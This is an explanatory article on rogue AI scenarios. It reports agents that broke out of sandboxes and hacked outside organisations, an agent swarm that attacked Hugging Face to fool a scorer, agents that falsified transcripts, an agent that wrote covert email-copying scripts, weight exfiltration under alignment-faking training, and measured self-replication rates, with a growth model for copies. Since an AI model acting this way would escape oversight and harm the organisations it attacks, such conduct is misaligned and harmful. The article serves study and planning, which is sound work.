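# Rogue AI scenarios of economic collapse and catastrophic war, and how to plan for them

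## What a rogue AI scenario is

In a rogue AI scenario, an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes economic or military harm on a national or global scale, and the people trying to stop it cannot. In one version, an AI program spreads through a country's banks and electricity companies. Card payments fail, hospitals run on generators, and engineers who clear the program from one network find it running in another two days later. Ministers do not know whether a rival state released the program or a domestic company lost control of it, but they have to decide whether to switch off the networks that still work and whether to treat the outage as an act of war.

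A rogue AI is an AI system that causes serious harm while acting outside the control of anyone trying to prevent that harm. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sets a higher threshold for harm in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, where he defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. The ruin of one country's economy might not meet that threshold, but it would be serious enough for a government to plan for.

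### Two origins and two harms

A rogue AI could arise in two ways. A hostile state or group may build an AI, or adapt an existing one, to do harm (adversary-built AI), or operators may lose control of an AI that nobody meant as a weapon. In Bengio's simplest example of the first, the method for building a dangerous AI becomes widely available, and one or a few people with genocidal aims use it. In his example of the second, an army or a company competing for market share gives its AI more autonomy to make it more effective, and the AI then pursues its assigned goal in ways its makers never intended.

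There are also two kinds of harm. An economic collapse is a deep fall in output, or a failure of payments, power or supply, that lasts months rather than days. A catastrophic war is one between major powers, or any war that could kill millions. Combining the two origins with the two harms gives four kinds of scenario, and the table gives an example of each.

| | Economic collapse | Catastrophic war |
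|---|---|---|
| **Adversary-built AI** | A hostile state releases an AI that disables a country's payment system and power grid, and that reappears after each clean-up. | An AI that an army built to destroy enemy computer networks goes on to attack the enemy's population, and the enemy retaliates. |
| **AI beyond its operators' control** | Large numbers of AI systems compete for energy or for ready money in financial markets, and drain the supply before people can step in. | An AI that no one controls disrupts a nuclear power's military communications, and its government takes the disruption for a rival's first strike. |

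The runaway military AI, adapted from one of Bengio's examples, fits two rows. The country under attack faces an adversary-built AI, while the army that built it has lost control of it. In a crisis, the victim can threaten or bargain with a maker who still controls the AI, but if the maker has lost control, a deal with them will not stop the attack.

People disagree about whether any state is building such an AI. The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* attributes the American race to build AI without guardrails to a belief that China is developing a hostile AI. The essay says this belief may well be true, but compares the race to the British-German naval rivalry before the First World War, in which each side's fears drove the other to arm.

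### Model weights and AI agents

Readers need two technical terms to follow any of these scenarios. The first is model weights. Most AI today runs on neural networks, which are webs of simple connected units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly on examples. Training a leading model takes a very large amount of computing, but the result is a file that can be copied, and anyone who has it can run the model on suitable computers. So switching off one machine does not get rid of an AI if a copy exists elsewhere. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them against theft.

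The second term, AI agent, means an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. A model by itself only turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer. An agent may create files, act on websites or pass work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. For example, a chatbot can explain how to make a bank transfer, whereas an agent with access to the account can make it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) singles out Anthropic's Claude Mythos as needing continuous study because systems that skilled at cyberattacks could power agents that carry out such attacks unaided.

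### Loss of control

"Loss of control" has a narrower meaning than "rogue AI". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, gives a widely used definition. It covers scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". An AI that still obeys the adversary who built it is therefore a rogue AI from its victims' point of view, but not a case of loss of control.

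The 2025 edition instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which the Singapore Consensus still uses. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, that this phrase left unclear whether a situation counted if people could reverse it, but only with extreme difficulty and expense. The 2026 definition includes such situations, although the glossary of the same edition keeps the old phrase.

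The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control more broadly, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues note that, on that wording, loss of control is arguably happening already. Their example is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. People regained control easily, so the episode falls well short of the international definition.

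Cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" call for different preparations from cases where it is "impossible", and Gruetzemacher (2026) bases his whole scheme in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* on this distinction. If regaining control is extremely costly but possible, a government needs a response plan for containing the AI, removing it, and restoring what the AI and the containment have broken. Such a plan is useless by definition when control cannot be regained, so only preparations completed beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher calls these resilience. He proposes, for instance, that autonomous machines should need cryptographic authorisation enforced in their hardware, and that people should keep a physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure quickly. These measures are meant to turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one, so that a response plan can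 be useful.

During an incident, people will probably not know for certain which kind it is, and by then it will be too late to build the hardware. This is a practical reason to prepare for both kinds.

An AI can cause people to lose control without taking control itself. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, disruption is enough, because a society that can no longer move food or money has lost control of something it cares about. The AI responsible could be far less capable than a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms people across the board). Chin and colleagues accept that losses of control in this sense have existed for a long time. The definition is too broad to distinguish rogue AI, but it does correct the assumption that only a machine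 takeover would count as loss of control.

### Three degrees, and a line in dollars

Stix and colleagues sort events by how bad they are and how hard they are to stop, and arrive at three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that people can contain with difficulty, possibly at great cost.
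- **Strict loss of control** covers events of the utmost severity and permanence, such as human extinction.

A dollar threshold separates the first two. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment, which asked what kinds of incident posed the greatest threat to the country. It counted earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure as national-level events if direct economic losses exceeded $100 million. For cyberattacks on data, the threshold was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjust the $1 billion for inflation to about $1.4 billion and treat anything below that as a Deviation. Many more incidents would have exceeded the lower threshold. The higher one fits their concern that a loose definition will lead people to raise false alarms.

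To compare scenarios they convert an estimated loss of D dollars into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1 scores 0, the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so a loss that scores 100 is almost 400,000 times as large as one that scores 62.

They then looked for scenarios to place on it and found 40 loss of control scenarios in 130 works. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. The least damaging came to $30 billion, about twenty times the threshold, so all 12 are more severe than a Deviation. Four end in human extinction, two in an engineered pandemic and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. Economic disruption and large-scale war, the harms a finance or defence ministry would worry about first, have only one scenario each.

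Severity and persistence are meant to be separate measures, but Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both, a weakness they partly concede. A sudden shock and a slow, persistent failure with the same total cost therefore get the same scores on both measures, though a planner would want to prepare for them quite differently.

Economic collapse and catastrophic war belong mostly to the middle degree. "Strict" also differs from Gruetzemacher's "impossible", because he expects some irreversible cases to leave humanity alive but permanently marginalised. Stix and colleagues leave that outcome out of their taxonomy because they consider it too uncertain to estimate its cost.

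### From theory to security planning

The worry that machines could escape human control is older than the electronic computer. Gruetzemacher traces it to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which the mathematician Alan Turing later cited in a piece published after his death. Bengio and colleagues note that two other founding figures of computing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, also raised it. For most of its history the worry was theoretical, because no existing machine was capable of escaping control.

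Gruetzemacher credits the change to experiments in 2024 and 2025 in which AI models behaved deceptively or interfered with attempts to shut them down. Lawmakers took up the term at about the same time. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI must identify, respond to and report. The EU code of practice classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which developers must assess and mitigate. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

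Security analysts began to handle rogue AI like other threats. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) treat it as a problem of "indications and warning", the intelligence term for watching for signs of a coming attack. Incident response plans are newer still, and Gruetzemacher dates most of the directly relevant work to the year before his paper.

Experts disagree about the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider loss of control implausible, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility" for such scenarios but still supports continued monitoring. There is a case for planning even while this disagreement continues. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) write that American leaders could foresee many of the forces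 behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms these events might take. They warn that AI could surprise leaders in the same way.

### What falls outside

Misuse of AI becomes a rogue AI scenario when the damage reaches national scale and people try to stop the system but cannot. Much of the harm that involves AI does not fit this description. For example, a fraudster who writes scam messages with a chatbot is misusing it, but other people can still stop the fraudster's use of it. AI companies frequently disable accounts they find in criminal use.

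Job losses are also a separate matter. Bengio and colleagues class them as systemic risks, which come from how AI changes society, and cite an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to general-purpose AI. If employers replace their staff with software, the software is doing what they bought it for. A stock market bubble in AI companies could also burst and cause a recession without any action by an AI.

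Slow dependence on AI is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues distinguish passive loss of control, in which a society relies on AI so heavily that people no longer make the important decisions, from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control. Gruetzemacher counts long overdependence as an "accidental" loss of control. Dependence alone does not meet the definition of a rogue AI, which requires a system that is causing serious harm and that people are trying and failing to stop. But it makes a rogue AI more dangerous, because people who have forgotten how to run a power grid by hand will hesitate to switch off the AI that runs it.

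### The chain of events

A full scenario has six steps: origin, means, harm, detection, containment and recovery. First, an AI comes to act against people, either because an adversary designed it to or because its operators lost control of it. It then needs the means to do large-scale damage, such as computers to run on and access to important systems. Harm follows if it can use those means to wreck an economy or start a war.

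In the remaining steps, the defenders have to notice the AI and work out what it is, stop it from spreading or acting (containment), and restore the services that the attack or the shutdown has interrupted (recovery). Gruetzemacher puts eradication, the removal of every working copy, between containment and recovery, because reconnecting the networks while a copy survives would let the AI spread and act again. Defenders can detect an AI before it does harm, and if its operators catch it while it is still gathering the means to attack, it may never reach a target such as a power grid.

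## How an AI comes to act against people

A hostile state or group can use a capable AI model as a weapon against an enemy and then lose control of it. Even without a hostile maker, a developer's own agent may break rules to finish an ordinary task, or training may give a model aims that its developer never intended. There are documented cases of hostile use and rule-breaking agents from 2025 and 2026. The argument that AI weapons will escape control is still theoretical, and there is little evidence for unintended aims.

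### Hostile use

Anyone who wants to attack with AI needs a capable model. A state can train its own. Other attackers can download a model with published weights, steal private weights, or rent access to a company's model. Bengio regards deliberate construction as the fastest route to a rogue AI. People who would kill on a vast scale are rare, he argues, and so far they have lacked the means. Building a nuclear bomb takes a lot of money and expertise, and the damage from one bomb is limited to a city or a region. With a powerful enough AI that understands ordinary language, an attacker would only have to give it an instruction.

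The best-known attack so far used a rented model. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, reported an espionage campaign by a group that it called GTG-1002 and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of decisions. It had detected the campaign in September and closed the group's accounts.

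Attackers no longer need the backing of a state. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) reports that an amateur used AI agents to compromise more than a dozen companies. In October 2026 the security firm Straiker said that criminals had used agents running on the models Claude, Grok and Kimi to target more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* (Business Today) reports that the agents collected passwords and customer data and got into bank accounts with little human help. The figure of 400 includes organisations that were targeted but not successfully breached, and nobody has independently verified the firm's findings across all of them.

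The developer of a rented model can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. In the Latin American case, the models reportedly refused some requests, and Anthropic revoked the credential the attackers were using. But the attackers responded to the refusals by switching to ready-made attack code. Once attackers run their own copy of a model, the developer has no account to close, so protecting private weights from theft is very important.

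According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, AI agents run by the start-up Cathedral broke into the systems of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, in under twelve hours, after Cathedral's human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. The agents reached internal messages, salary information and some customers' contact details. Anthropic, which pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems, said that the agents had not accessed its source code or model weights and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. A foreign intelligence service could spend far longer on the attempt and would have no reason to report what it found.

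These attacks show that hostile groups already hand over much of an attack to AI, but none involved an AI that meets the definition of rogue. The attackers were after secrets and money, people directed the work, and the developers could cut off the accounts they found.

### A weapon that escapes its maker

An army that builds an AI for cyberwar wants it to keep working when the enemy tries to stop it. The AI may have to act without orders if communications fail, and move elsewhere if defenders find it. These abilities would make it hard for the army to call the AI back.

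Bengio explains his example of the runaway military AI in terms of subgoals, the intermediate aims an AI sets itself to reach the goal people gave it. The AI might work out that it needs more data and experience, and that the enemy's people are an obstacle.

A malfunction could have the same result. Stix and colleagues distinguish "pure malfunctions" from misalignment, in which an AI's aims differ from what its makers intended, and they expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers solve misalignment. An enemy might also seize the weapon. Stix and colleagues found that American defence documents sometimes use "loss of control" to mean an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon.

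The maker's best chance to prevent an escape comes before release. Stix and colleagues advise giving any AI only the permissions its task needs. An army could do this by limiting which networks the weapon can access and how long it can run. But commanders at war have reasons to loosen these limits, especially if they think their opponent has done so. Nobody has publicly documented an AI weapon escaping in this way, so these arguments remain untested.

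### The break-in at Hugging Face

An agent that exceeds its scope starts with a legitimate task. The developer gives it a goal, tools and limits. The agent meets an obstacle and gets past it by doing something the limits forbid. In the most thoroughly investigated case, in July 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

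OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep them off the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not let anyone in. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks that no model had ever solved.

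OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages in internal software they shared. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three researchers inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning that the models write out before they act.

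Between 8 and 13 July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They held back because a published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect that an automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they expected records stored there to show how the scorer worked.

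OpenAI had never set up the second check. The agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack served no purpose even by their own reasoning.

About 700 agents took part. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

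OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected the results to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

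Agents also planted false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined. Every falsification found was a small trial, and the agents' reasoning about tampering concerned only the automated scorer, not human reviewers.

The behaviour had started two months earlier, and OpenAI had several chances to stop it. The table draws on OpenAI's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
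|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training, cut off from files that their tasks required, left one another notes and later reached the internet. | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May. |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the shared software. | An alert led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic made the shared software crash. | OpenAI found the intrusion, took the software offline and fixed the flaw. It resumed the tests on 7 July. |
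| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. |
| 19–20 July | Agents took over parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. | An alert prompted an investigation. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face and stopped the tests. |

When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and the chronology supports this. Stopping the earlier agents also had not removed the keys and code they left behind, which matters for anyone planning a clean-up. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

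The independent investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the main model, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents read much of them. These agents ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The broad outline of the attack is still fairly well established, because Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the intrusion separately before comparing evidence.

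OpenAI expects hostile groups to imitate what its agents did by accident. It calls attacks by coordinated agents a credible near-term threat to businesses and predicts they will be more sophisticated than this incident.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three outside organisations. The models were playing "capture the flag", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). In this exercise a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine, but in these three cases the machines belonged to real organisations. Meta reported a similar break-in on 5 August, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. The security start-up Irregular had run the tests for Meta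 and Google. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had let its model reach the internet.

Some agents broke into systems while doing work unrelated to hacking. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.

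Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours tracing this and related activity through public data for the company Asymmetric Security (*Rogue Agents Investigation*, 2026). They concluded that someone had probably asked the agents to research public health and other statistics, and that the agents began to get around their sandbox's limits when they could not retrieve the figures. The agents also probed the websites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic, among others. Some records had disappeared, so public evidence alone could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data.

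*ИИ-агенты OpenAI обошли защиту сайтов и вывели криптовалюту с чужого кошелька* (2026), a Russian-language news report, summarises four incidents from June that OpenAI later described. In one, a model collecting information from a government statistics website bypassed the site's access checks and downloaded data that the site had blocked. In another, a model updating a cryptocurrency trading application spent tokens from someone else's wallet on a test network. Its reasoning raised the question of permission but concluded that using the tokens was acceptable because they were worthless.

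In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw more persistent behaviour from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which it had asked to break into a simulated network. The model created fake identities and used them to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In its review, published on 23 October, Anthropic said the model was very difficult to turn away from the attack once it had begun. Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people did not reliably stop it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

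In a later case, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task, to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test involved. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, also in Russian, reports that they sent more than 36,000 requests in three hours and posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

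### Aims that nobody intended

In all these cases, people had set the goal and the agents pursued it by forbidden means. Training might also give a model a goal of its own. Developers reward results that stand in for what they want, and a model can sometimes produce those results without doing what they want. Bengio compares this to addiction. Evolution gave animals pleasure as a guide to survival, but a drug can produce pleasure without helping them survive. An AI that had learned to pursue its reward in this way might treat people's attempts to correct it as obstacles. Control over its surroundings would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so it might seek that control even if nobody had trained it to.

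OpenAI's records show part of this process. During training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Another needed to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the website did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Each reward made similar behaviour more likely. In one training run that contributed to the Hugging Face model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also rose sharply, and OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of training agents to work together through an approved tool.

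Training produced habits that OpenAI had not intended. But those habits served the tasks OpenAI had set, so they are weak evidence that a model would pursue aims of its own.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that is harder to explain by the agent's task. After a reset of its working context, the agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour might stem from training the model to resist prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads). The incident suggests that training against one danger could produce another, though a single set of unused scripts does not establish that the agent had a lasting hostile aim.

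A developer can interrupt this route during training, by checking which behaviour earns a reward, or afterwards, by testing the model before anyone depends on it. OpenAI found much of the cheating only when it searched old training records after the Hugging Face incident. The models had openly described the cheating in their written reasoning, so closer monitoring could have caught at least some of it earlier.

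### Misconfigured tests or a warning

The Associated Press reports that critics of the AI industry blame many of these incidents on the companies' own security lapses. Considerable evidence supports this view. The Hugging Face agents ran with safeguards switched off and faced impossible tasks. Most of them used a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI calls the result an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events.

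The motives also seem fairly harmless. OpenAI said that its models had not acted with malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, came to a similar view while working on his company's own report. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, it found that attacks on infrastructure could become more than 100 times rarer.

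Misconfiguration explains how agents could reach outside systems, but not why they broke into them. The agents at Hugging Face recognised that they were out of bounds and carried on. The first attempts to get out of OpenAI's sandbox in May came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet, and the agents in Australia seem to have been gathering statistics. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

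The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own early experiments and applies to agents that run with the company's protections. Someone who stole the weights would not use those protections, and a laboratory measuring a model's full abilities would switch some of them off. One of the Hugging Face investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one.

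The incidents are much weaker evidence of a lasting escape. The Hugging Face agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end the attack by stopping the runs. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents waited for it to come back. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. The computer scientist Stuart Russell nevertheless calls such episodes "significant loss of control events", because agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He warns that the same could happen in financial markets. It is doubtful whether the case meets the stricter international definition of loss of control, since OpenAI regained control within days, although it had to rebuild some of its systems. The break-in would probably count as a Deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues use.

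The incidents also don't reveal an aim to harm society. The Hugging Face agents' reasoning was about test scores. The terms of the independent investigation excluded the question of whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances, so it remains open. But a swarm could do great damage without such an aim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers. His forecast depends on abilities that the July agents did not demonstrate.

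By November 2026 people had begun to suspect AI in failures that had ordinary causes. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration suffered disruptions that month, the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more mundane explanations: a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a router installation at the aviation agency.

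## What a rogue AI would need to do large-scale harm

An AI that acts against people can do little damage from one machine that its operators can switch off. To harm a whole country, it would need somewhere to run, a way to copy itself, money or stolen resources, the skill to break into other systems, and a way to affect the physical world. Researchers have measured most of these abilities, usually one at a time. By December 2026 the best models could take over a well-protected test network without human help. Researchers have much less evidence that an AI could keep itself running for weeks while people tried to remove it.

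### Five things it would depend on

Gruetzemacher names five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI outside human control would depend on: data centres, networks, power, production and autonomous robots. He argues that it would need all five to function globally, but could survive locally or regionally with only some of them. He does not say which ones, so the table gives a plausible division based on what each kind provides.

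| Dependency | To survive in one place | To last worldwide without people's help |
|---|---|---|
| **Data centres** | One suitable computer | Many sites, so that the loss of one does not matter |
| **Power** | A supply to that computer, such as a generator | Working grids or generators wherever there are copies |
| **Networks** | Only for spreading or attacking elsewhere | Links between the sites, and from them to any target |
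| **Production** | Only when parts wear out | Factories that make new chips and other equipment |
| **Robots** | Only if people stop doing repairs | Machines that can build, repair and transport things |

The only things a rogue AI needs on site are therefore a computer and a power supply. It needs its own production and robots only if it has to manage without human labour. Until then, it could use the power stations and factories that people keep running for their own purposes. An economic collapse takes months, so an AI could cause one while relying on those facilities, without any robots of its own.

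This dependence also limits what an AI could destroy and still survive. If it brought down a country's power grid, it would cut the electricity to many of the computers it runs on. To keep running, it would need copies abroad or at sites with their own generators.

### Somewhere to run

Most leading AI models run on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), and few computers on the internet have suitable ones. A rogue AI could rent machines with these chips, break into them, or use ones that a backer provides. Renting can involve an identity check, and Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the checks for cloud computing. Breaking in avoids the check, but the AI must find a poorly protected machine with the right chips.

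The hardware needed to run a modest AI is cheap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, tested several models with published weights. The smaller ones ran on a single GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and the largest ran on a pair of more powerful GPUs at $5 to $8 an hour. The smaller models would also fit on the best consumer graphics cards.

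More capable AIs can run in fewer places. The most capable private models may need far more hardware, and an AI running on one of them would also have to get its weights out of the developer's computers or build a substitute elsewhere.

Gruetzemacher describes two scenarios that fit this trade-off. In the first, a highly capable AI has just escaped and still relies on a few identifiable computers, a short period he calls the "self-exfiltration window". In the second, a swarm of weaker AIs has spread across cloud servers and household devices and is hard to remove. The self-exfiltration window matters because an AI can use extra computing power to become more capable. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting loss of control from public data, describes this as a feedback loop that human adversaries do not have.

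### Copying itself

In November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues, it treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Researchers have since tested parts of this process separately, and in 2026 they tested the whole process in a laboratory.

To make a working copy of itself, an AI would need to copy more than its weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, functional replica on other machines without human supervision. This replica includes the model's application code and the software it runs in.

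The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has 20 tests, called RepliBench, of the steps an AI would need to copy itself, which are obtaining weights, obtaining computers, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models from summer 2025 exceeded 60 per cent. Models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as getting money and computing power, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

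An AI that scores well on tests of separate steps may still be unlikely to complete them all in sequence. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. It would also have to avoid detection throughout. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try.

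Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence by telling agents to break into a prepared server and install a working AI on it. They counted a run as a success if the installed AI answered requests. The best model with published weights, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 81 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves.

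These rates exclude refusals, which were common for some models. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs. It succeeded in 19 per cent of the remaining runs, or 7 per cent of all runs. But the researchers found that rewording the task could get around refusals, and someone who holds a model's weights can also train it not to refuse.

In a further experiment, each new copy had to attack the next machine. Starting from a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy could have continued. In their more controlled tests of the largest Qwen model, however, the success rate fell to 9 per cent at the second machine and 6 per cent at the third.

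The Palisade study demonstrates every step from break-in to working copy, but on easy targets. Each had one simple weakness and no defensive software, and the researchers gave the agents its address. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with GPUs. This helps explain why *Signals in the Noise*, published a month later, still describes agents as unable to replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques.

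The AISI and Palisade figures do not cover models released since the spring of 2026, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

A model that is able to replicate itself may not try to. By the end of 2025, AISI had found no model trying to replicate spontaneously, but experimenters can provoke attempts. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. An adversary could also simply instruct a model to spread.

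As AI models' measured ability to replicate autonomously rose, developers gave it less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated this ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but had dropped it from its thresholds by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

### Money, and when a population of copies grows

An AI that rents its computers has to pay for them. Suppose that each copy earns r dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run, and that starting a new copy costs k dollars. Hosting companies and police shut down a fraction d of the copies each hour. Replacing those losses costs d × k dollars an hour for each copy in the population. If the AI spends its whole surplus on new copies, the population grows only if:

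r > c + d × k

Its growth rate per hour is (r − c) / k − d.

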